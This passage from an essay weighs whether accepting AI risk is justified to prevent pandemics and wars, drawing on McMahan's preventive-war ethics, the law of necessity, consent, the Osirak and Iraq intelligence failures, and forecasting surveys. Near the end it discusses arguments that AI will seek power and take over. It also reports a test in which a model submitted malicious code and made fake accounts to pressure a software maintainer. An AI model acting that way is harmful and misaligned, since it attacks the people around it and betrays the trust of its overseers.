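The clearest way to become liable to defensive force is to commit an earlier offence, such as the kidnapping in McMahan's reply to Ferzan. The offence must be one that could justify some defence by itself, and it must make the offender responsible for an increased risk of a later attack. If a violent husband who is holding his wife captive also cheats on his taxes, the tax fraud doesn't make him liable. McMahan applies this to Iraq in 2003. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, it would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire. That breach alone would not have justified a war, but together with the future threat it might have.

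People can also become liable by planning an attack, as the enemy does in the Paralysis Case. McMahan's example of a state doing this is Iraq, with its Osirak reactor, and he considers it important that Israel's raid harmed no innocent people. He writes that there were no casualties because Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. But most accounts say that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and some of them had probably played no part in planning an attack.

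The third and most disputed way is to form a settled intention. McMahan changes the Paralysis Case so that the enemy has made no preparations but has decided to kill the patient once she can't move. He tells her so because he wants her to know that he has beaten her. McMahan thinks the announcement matters only as evidence of his decision. That decision has already forced her to choose between killing him and living with a high risk that he will kill her.

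In all three cases the person has done something, even if he only made up his mind. The boy has only a disposition, which he did not choose.

### Why most soldiers are not liable

Walzer objected that preventive war kills soldiers who are not threatening anyone. McMahan rejects Walzer's account of who is a legitimate target but reaches a similar conclusion. While a government is still planning an attack, the people responsible are mostly politicians and senior officers, who he thinks are rarely suitable targets. The soldiers who would carry out the plan may know nothing about it, which makes most of them more like the boy than like the patient's enemy.

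Recent wars fit this only partly. In 2025 and 2026, Israel and the United States targeted Iran's leaders and commanders, but they also attacked missile forces and air defences, where probably few of the soldiers had much to do with planning a nuclear attack.

McMahan considers two arguments that ordinary soldiers are liable after all. The first is that they would obey an order to fight an unjust war. But if a willingness to obey made people liable, most of humanity would be liable, since nearly every soldier in history and most civilians would obey such an order too. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that most people would give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks if an experimenter told them to.

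The other argument is that soldiers who enlist voluntarily have committed themselves in advance to whatever their government decides. McMahan finds this fairly plausible. Once the government starts to plan an unjust attack, their enlistment contributes to the threat, even if they know nothing about the plan. But this has the odd result that a soldier who enlisted six years ago could become liable to attack today because of a government meeting he never hears about.

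Even if we accept this, it doesn't cover everyone in uniform. Conscripts bear much less responsibility than volunteers, and soldiers who will have left the army before the attack bear none for it. McMahan concludes that preventive war inevitably means attacking some people who are barely liable and others who are not liable at all. That could be justified only if not going to war would be disastrous, and a government would have to judge this without favouring its own citizens.

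### Nobody is liable to AI risk

None of McMahan's three bases for liability applies to a natural pandemic, and some of the soldiers who would fight a war in 2050 have not been born. A rival government that is planning to dominate the world with AI might be liable for its plans, but this liability would cover a small number of officials.

Preventive war is at least directed at the country that seems dangerous. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill people everywhere, including newborn children, who threaten no one. So accepting AI risk to prevent pandemics and wars needs a lesser-evil justification, which raises the standard of proof. It is not enough for AI to remove slightly more risk than it adds, for example by reducing the total from 10 per cent to 9.

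### The plea of necessity in international law

International law has a plea of almost this kind, called "necessity", though it has several conditions besides the lack of a less harmful alternative. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes it as a defence for a state that can protect an essential interest only by breaking an obligation to a "less imperilled State". The other state need not have done anything wrong. In 1995, for instance, Canada seized a Spanish fishing ship on the high seas and said this was necessary to stop overfishing.

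The International Law Commission set out the conditions in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility, which it completed in 2001:

- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril".
- It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.
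- The obligation itself must not rule out the plea.

The plea can't excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression. It also doesn't settle who should pay compensation. The Commission notes in its commentary that without the possibility of compensation, a state could shift the burden of protecting itself onto an innocent third state.

The best-known ruling on how near a peril must be is the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and shipping. In 1989 Hungary suspended its part of the work and then abandoned the dam at Nagymaros, arguing that a "state of ecological necessity" allowed this. It feared, among other things, that the dams would pollute the groundwater and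 damage the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, answered that Hungary was exaggerating and that engineers could solve most of the problems.

The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary's environment was an essential interest. It said that "imminent" means immediate or near, and that a possibility of harm is not enough. But it added that a long-term danger can count as imminent once the harm is proven to be "certain and inevitable", "however far off it might be". This is close to the evidential view of imminence.

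### Why Hungary lost

Hungary lost mainly because it could not show that the harm was certain. In June 1989 a committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects. The Court didn't decide which side had the better science, because the uncertainty was enough to defeat the plea.

Hungary could also have added gravel to the river to offset erosion of the riverbed, and purified river water for Budapest. These measures would have cost more, but the Court did not accept cost as an excuse. Talks that might have changed the project were also still going on.

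Finally, the Court held that Hungary had helped to create the situation. It had signed the treaty after many studies. In 1983 it had asked to slow the work down, mostly to save money, then early in 1989 to speed it up, and about three months later it stopped work. Hungary accepted that it would have owed its partner compensation even if it had won on all these points.

The Hungarian judge, Herczegh (1997), complained in his dissent in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* that the Court had given ecological considerations only "a very modest place" in its decision. The Academy's committee had said that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the completion of the Gabčíkovo works. If a state can prove a danger only by first creating it, a plea that requires proof can't help to prevent it. The International Law Commission later softened the requirement a little, writing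 that some uncertainty about the future does not rule out the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

A state that released a dangerous AI and pleaded necessity would probably lose for similar reasons. Another pandemic is almost certain eventually, but one that threatens humanity's survival is not. A background risk of 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent a century, is serious but far from "certain and inevitable". Governments can also stockpile vaccines, monitor new diseases and negotiate arms control, though these measures are slower and more expensive. And the release would endanger everyone else's survival, which is surely an essential interest of the international community.

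The law requires less evidence when a state restrains its own dangerous activities. Under the precautionary principle, states should not put off measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI now, even though experts disagree about the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, so their conclusion is not settled law. But the lower standard of evidence makes sense, because a government should need less proof to limit a danger it controls than to impose one on other people.

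*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) takes precaution further and asks whether anyone should build AGI at all. It argues that general intelligence may be inherently dangerous, yet most work on AI ethics assumes that AGI should be built and addresses only how to do so safely. But as with preventive war, precaution can support either building AGI or refraining, because pandemics are also uncertain, serious and irreversible. It most clearly favours measures that reduce one danger without adding to the other, such as stockpiling vaccines, rather than building superintelligence.

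### When the people at risk are also the people protected

The best reply to all this is that AI would both endanger and protect everyone, whereas quarantine and preventive war harm some people to protect others. The boy loses his freedom to keep other people safe, and soldiers die in a preventive war to protect citizens of another country. The person at risk also benefits in Bostrom's surgery analogy and in vaccination, where a child runs a tiny risk of a severe reaction in return for protection against measles.

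If this is right, the defensive argument no longer has to meet the standard for a lesser evil. A surgeon only has to show that an operation is the patient's best option, not that it averts far more harm than it risks. Similarly, if AI would reduce each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 18 per cent to 10 per cent, nobody would be sacrificed for anyone else, and everyone would have a self-interested reason to agree.

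Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on the ethics of risk to suggest that it could matter here whether the people at risk consent, whether they are the ones who stand to gain, and who makes the decision. It could also matter whether the risk serves to prevent harm or to provide what Knutsson calls a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, although this adds slightly to the danger for pedestrians, but we may not do so to make a passenger's pleasant evening more pleasant.

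By this standard, AI that designs vaccines is like the drive to hospital, but much of what AI companies sell is not. A developer who defends taking risks with AI because it could prevent pandemics should not then add the value of better films to make the benefits outweigh the risks. The people who decide whether to take these risks also stand to gain more than most. If AI kills everyone, a company's owners will die too, but if it succeeds, they will receive a much larger share of the profits than other people.

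### Consent

Häggström asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with our two closest relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver at least asked, whereas Häggström points out that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

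Häggström proposes democratic consent rather than a veto for every person, because such a veto would stop almost any large project. Yet he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and Häggström wrote in August 2025 that these conditions didn't exist.

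Democratic consent is reasonable for dangers that people can't accept or refuse individually, but it weakens the comparison with surgery. A surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient even if most of the ward votes for it, and an American majority can't consent to a risk on behalf of people in India. People also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Aaronson would accept at most a 2 per cent chance of extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". A patient who accepts less risk than others can refuse an operation without preventing them from having it, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence.

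Compulsory vaccination may be a better comparison, since it overrides individual refusals. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law under which a man was fined five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccine. But an elected legislature had passed the law, smallpox was already spreading in his city, and doctors had used the vaccine for about a century. None of these conditions would hold for a company that launched superintelligence to prevent a pandemic in 2050.

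Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would be fatal. Imminence matters here because there may be no time to ask the people at risk, which has little to do with how good the evidence is. When a danger is decades away, there usually is time to ask. Someone who argues for accepting AI risk to prevent distant catastrophes therefore can't rely on the exception for emergencies.

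A supporter of AI could answer that nobody has consented to pandemics either, and that a ban would deprive people of protection they may want. That loss matters, so a refusal to build AI needs a public justification too. But this argument gives a company no special authority to decide for everyone else.

Surveys do not show what chance of extinction from AI people would accept in return for protection from pandemics and wars. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64 per cent thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024. These results are compatible, since someone can think AI does more harm than good without thinking that creating it is always wrong.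 But neither question covered the trade-off between extinction risk and protection.

It is also hard to know how seriously to take the answers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps some voters think that politicians can't do anything about it, and others may not have thought much about their answer, but neither explanation would mean that they consent to the risk.

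### Old and young

Even if AI protects everyone, it need not protect everyone equally. Suppose a person would live another L years if no catastrophe happened, and that the background risk r is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Without AI, the person can expect to live

(1 − e^(−rL)) ÷ r

more years. If AI ends the background risk but has a probability x of killing everyone at launch, the person can expect (1 − x) × L years instead. The table gives the highest AI risk at which the launch doesn't shorten a person's expected life, with a background risk of 0.2 per cent a year. The last column uses Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for life expectancy without ageing.

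| Years left | If AI ends only the background risk | If AI also stops ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 70 | 7% | 95% |

If AI prevents only pandemics and wars, young people gain more because they would have faced those dangers for longer. With an AI risk of 5 per cent, a person with 70 years left gains about 14 months on average, while a person with 10 years left loses about five months. The older person then bears a risk for the younger one's benefit, so a launch at 5 per cent can't be defended as in everyone's interest. To avoid shortening anyone's expected life, the AI risk would have to be below 1 per cent, and lower still if that is to include people with only a year or two to live.

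If AI also stops ageing, the conflict is mostly about timing. Older people may not live to benefit from a launch in 15 years, while most young people can wait for a safer one. Supporters who combine the two arguments can say that every age group gains something, but they then rely on a cure for ageing as well as on defence against pandemics and wars.

The figures leave out a lot. Covid-19 was most dangerous to older people, so preventing a similar disease would help them more than the table suggests. Many grandparents would gladly give up five months for their grandchildren, but they should be asked rather than assumed to agree. In theory, developers could compensate those who lose out, as society would compensate the boy in quarantine. They would have to do so before the launch, because an extinction would leave nobody to make or receive the payments.

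### Whether imposing a risk violates a right

A further objection is that imposing a risk can wrong people even if it never harms them. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out. Most people would still say that the man violated the sleeper's rights, and that the pleasure he got couldn't justify it.

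It is hard to say exactly what this right is. If we have a right against any risk at all, our neighbours violate it whenever they make toast, since a toaster can start a fire. Suppose instead that we have a right only against risks above some level, such as one in 500,000. Then a man could play Russian roulette on us without violating it, if he picked his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contained a bullet. But this still seems much worse than making toast, even if the chance of death is the same.

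A minimum level also makes it too easy to justify spreading a risk over many people. Smith borrows an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond creates a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm to one neighbour. Using the river creates a one-in-a-million risk for each of a million people, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that it will harm at least one of them. If only the risk to the neighbour is high enough to violate a right, the river absurdly looks like the better choice.

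McCarthy concludes that we have a right against every risk, however small, but that good enough reasons can outweigh it. If I suddenly fall ill and can survive only by taking some of your medicine without asking, I may take it, although I infringe your right to it. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to outweigh, because wanting a piece of toast would then be enough.

The puzzles about tiny risks, such as that of making toast, mostly don't arise for AI, because some of the people who want to build it accept a risk far above any sensible minimum. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, but one of his models starts with a 20 per cent risk, which is higher than the 17 per cent chance of death from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. On McCarthy's view, developers could still try to show that preventing pandemics and wars outweighs everyone's right not to be exposed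 to the risk. Their case would be much easier to make if people had consented, because people who freely accept a risk give up their complaint against it.

Smith suggests asking how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. If a toaster burns down the house next door, something unusual must have gone wrong, and we would look for an explanation. If someone pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in it and it fires, nothing unusual has happened. This distinction could matter for AI even if the risk were small. Some people expect an AI catastrophe only if a normally reliable system fails in a strange way, which would make building it more like using a toaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone without any unusual failure, so on their view launching one is much more like pulling the trigger.

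## Whether future threats can be foreseen and removed

Anyone who puts people at risk to prevent a threat relies on two forecasts: that the threat will become real if nobody acts, and that acting will remove it. Nobody can yet check such forecasts about the pandemics and wars of 2050, but governments have made many about one another's weapons programmes, and investigators later checked a few of them.

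### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, most American intelligence agencies thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it, according to a National Intelligence Estimate. They also thought it had biological weapons, mobile plants for making more, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons.

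After the invasion of Iraq, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and programmes that intelligence agencies had described. It found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, no stocks of biological weapons or mobile plants for making them, and no large stocks of chemical weapons. The agencies had been right about little except Iraq's missiles, which exceeded the UN's range limits. The WMD Commission (2005), the presidential commission that investigated the failure, told George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

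The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq explains how this happened. Nearly everything the agencies knew about the mobile plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The nuclear case rested mainly on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes. Iraq could have used these in centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They had begun to ask for proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some took the lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. The commission called the result a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

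The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. If that is right, even an honest intelligence service can be badly wrong about a country it has watched closely for years.

The agencies had earlier underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. That surprise helped make them so suspicious later. A government therefore can't correct for such mistakes by assuming that its analysts always exaggerate.

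### The Osirak raid

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 is the usual example of prevention that worked. The Israeli government explained the next day, in the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), that it had learned the reactor would start up in early July or early September. It argued that bombing the reactor after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people, so Israel would have had to let Iraq make bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

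This argument conflates two deadlines. The chance to bomb the reactor without causing fallout was probably about to end, but it's much less clear that Israel had only weeks left to stop Iraq from getting a bomb.

On 19 June the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution also noted that, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, inspections in Iraq had been satisfactory so far.

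Early reports may explain why McMahan wrongly wrote that the raid caused no casualties. The Israeli government said that none of the 100 to 150 foreign experts employed at the reactor was hurt. According to an American situation report of 8 June (National Security Archive, 1981), the Italian ambassador believed that the raid had caused some Iraqi casualties and no French or Italian ones. But the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Eyewitnesses Say Planes Avoided Civilian Areas* reports that the French government soon learned that a 25-year-old engineer, Damien Chaussepied, had died. Ten Iraqi soldiers also died, though it isn't certain that Israeli bombs killed them, because Iraqi gunners hit one of their own positions while firing at the last jet (The Aviationist, *Operation Opera*, 2017).

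Unless helping to build the reactor made Chaussepied liable to be killed, McMahan needs a lesser-evil justification for killing him. That justification depends on how much harm the raid averted, so it isn't enough that eleven deaths are few compared with the hundreds of thousands that a nuclear attack might cause.

The attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor may not have averted any threat. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Estimates of what the reactor could have made in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), with Iraqi and French estimates in between. Iraqi workers would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times to get enough for one bomb, without being noticed by the French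 technicians who were always there. If France had noticed, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released an imprisoned physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of the reactor while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

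Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite a lot of waste, Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises this research, describes the nuclear programme before the raid as basically drifting.

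Some evidence suggests that Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981. In 1975 he publicly called the purchase of the French reactors the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter also reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979, but this claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, whom another Iraqi scientist and a former co-author have accused of exaggerating his role. Saddam probably had the ambition before 1981 but no organised effort to achieve it.

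Jeremy Tamsett, who offers the best defence of the raid, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. He thinks this was because the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was harder to produce. Reiter answers that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 with either material, because its scientists had not yet solved several problems of weapon design. Reiter's argument seems stronger, though we can't test what would have happened without the raid.

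The Gulf War and the inspections that followed it stopped the Iraqi programme. Both happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, which Israel could hardly have planned on. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that, without them, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. In the expected-harm test, e is the share of the harm that acting would remove, and it may have been negative at Osirak, meaning that the strike increased the harm it was meant to prevent.

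### Iran by late 2026

Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from October 2011, examines when such attacks work. After an attack, a state that has only begun nuclear research may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, but one that can already produce its own nuclear material can rebuild faster and has a new reason to want a deterrent. The brief warned that bombing Iran might speed up its work on a weapon, drive the programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

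The strikes of 2025 and 2026, whose legality lawyers still dispute, have tested part of this warning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes almost all of Iran's known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged in June 2025. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that he saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites, as the Indian news agency PTI reported in *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

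However, the outside world knows much less about Iran's nuclear program than it did before. Iran may still have 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which experts in ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) say could be enough for up to ten bombs if processed further. Without access to the sites, Grossi can't tell where the uranium is or what condition it is in, NEWSru.co.il reported in *Глава МАГАТЭ заявил* (2026). The agency had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but Israel attacked that day. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over another site, at Pickaxe Mountain,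 which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb.

It is harder to find out whether the strikes changed what Iran wants. Western officials judged in June 2026 that Iran was more likely to seek a bomb secretly than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* (2026). American intelligence analysts did not expect more strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Both claims deserve the same caution as the American estimate of 2002, because they reached the public through unnamed officials and concern the intentions of a government whose bombed sites inspectors cannot enter.

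One of Trump's stated aims in February 2026 was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, as Sullivan (2026) recounts in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* The strikes have delayed Iran's nuclear work at the sites that outsiders know about. Nobody can say for how long, because they also led Iran to shut out the inspectors who could have measured the delay.

### Estimates for pandemics, war and AI

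Forecasters can estimate the risk of threats decades ahead by counting similar events in the past or by asking people for their judgement. Counting works best for pandemics. In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate the chance of one as severe as Covid-19 at about 2 per cent a year. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in the next 75 years would be 78 per cent. But no epidemic in those records came close to killing everyone, so they provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

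Wars between great powers are rarer, and estimates of them rely more on opinion. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and forecasters, and about 40 per cent of them expected a world war within ten years. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability of war, because someone who thinks a war is slightly more likely than not gives the same answer as someone who is nearly certain of it. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, instead asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among 110 experts and 1 per cent among 41 experienced forecasters.

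No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so its probability can't be estimated from past cases. In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The respondents know a lot about AI, but most have no record as forecasters.

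In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters the same question about each of the three threats, so that the threats could be compared. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting events a few months or years ahead. The participants spent months exchanging arguments and had a financial incentive to persuade one another. The table gives their median estimates for 2100. A "catastrophe" here kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in each of the first three rows are specialists in that risk.

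| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens combined. This weakens the defensive argument if its aim is to save humanity from extinction. Even the experts' figures for those two dangers add up to only about 0.02 per cent a year, a tenth of the lowest background risk in the timing model. At that level of risk, with the model's other assumptions unchanged, the best wait would be about 46 years.

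The argument for building AI to prevent other catastrophes is stronger for those that most people would survive. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. If AI could prevent most nuclear wars without adding other dangers, then by their estimates building it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe on that scale.

Months of argument did little to bring the two groups closer to agreement. In a 2023 follow-up, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss it for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Both groups had read much of the same evidence, so more reading alone is unlikely to settle the question.

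### How good the forecasters have been

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September.

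This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low figures for AI. They may have thought a catastrophe unlikely partly because they thought powerful AI was a long way off. But people who underestimate progress don't necessarily underestimate danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship in its tournament between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they had forecast. Company leaders, who came closest on progress in Todd's comparison, also have a financial interest in expecting rapid progress.

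Fast AI progress brings forward whatever protection AI can offer, but it leaves safety researchers less time to reduce the risk from AI before somebody builds the most dangerous systems.

### AI as a defence against pandemics and a cause of them

The institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk found a similar forecasting error. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach this level before 2030, but tests suggested that an OpenAI model had already done so in April 2025.

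At 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of such an epidemic within 20 years is about 6 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent it is 26 per cent. So if these experts are right, AI will have created a large part of the pandemic risk that it might one day remove. They also thought that compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4 per cent. Neither measure requires superintelligence, which weakens the claim that accepting AI risk is necessary.

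The study measured opinion, but the best experiment so far is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory, on tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

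The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. We can also learn little from it about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and might benefit more from advice.

Developers' assessments are more worrying, but they are partly precautionary. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which concerns known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such assessments would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

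AI also has defensive uses. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with some help from specialised models. Laboratory tests gave evidence that some of the proteins bound to each of five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the share of designs that worked at about 11 per cent. Proteins that bind to part of a virus can become drugs or tests for infection, so this ability might one day help against a new disease.

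But designing a molecule is often the quick part of developing a drug. Moderna's scientists designed their Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after trials on tens of thousands of people. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expects AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology more than drug development, which needs slow and expensive experiments. AI also can't remove regulatory delays just by being better at biology. MacAskill notes that the key American meeting to approve the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

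Practical work also limits attackers, as the novices found, but a defender has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. It is not yet clear whether AI raises or lowers pandemic risk overall. That will probably depend more on DNA screening, safeguards and factories than on how intelligent the models become.

### Whether AI would prevent wars

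There is even less evidence that AI would prevent wars. MacAskill expects it to produce tools that help people cooperate and govern well, but also drone swarms, new biological weapons and other weapons nobody has yet imagined. He argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would still think and negotiate only as fast as they do now.

To show what this would mean, he imagines the events of the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks". An AI adviser might help a president think more clearly in such a crisis. But the argument for building AI to prevent wars depends on it doing this reliably for every government involved,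 and nobody yet has evidence that it would.

### The same standard for AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a future threat, so the case for expecting one should be held to the same tests as the case against Iraq. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines a leading argument for expecting such a catastrophe, which starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal and concludes that advanced AI systems will try to take power from humanity.

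Thorstad thinks this conclusion needs a much stronger premise. Money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To expect a catastrophe, we have to believe that many AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this. Researchers have trained simple systems that learned the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests it was supposed to open. Thorstad thinks none of these examples comes close to the kind of failure that a catastrophe would require.

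To support this, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Newer evidence makes such answers less reassuring. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published that October, reports that the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

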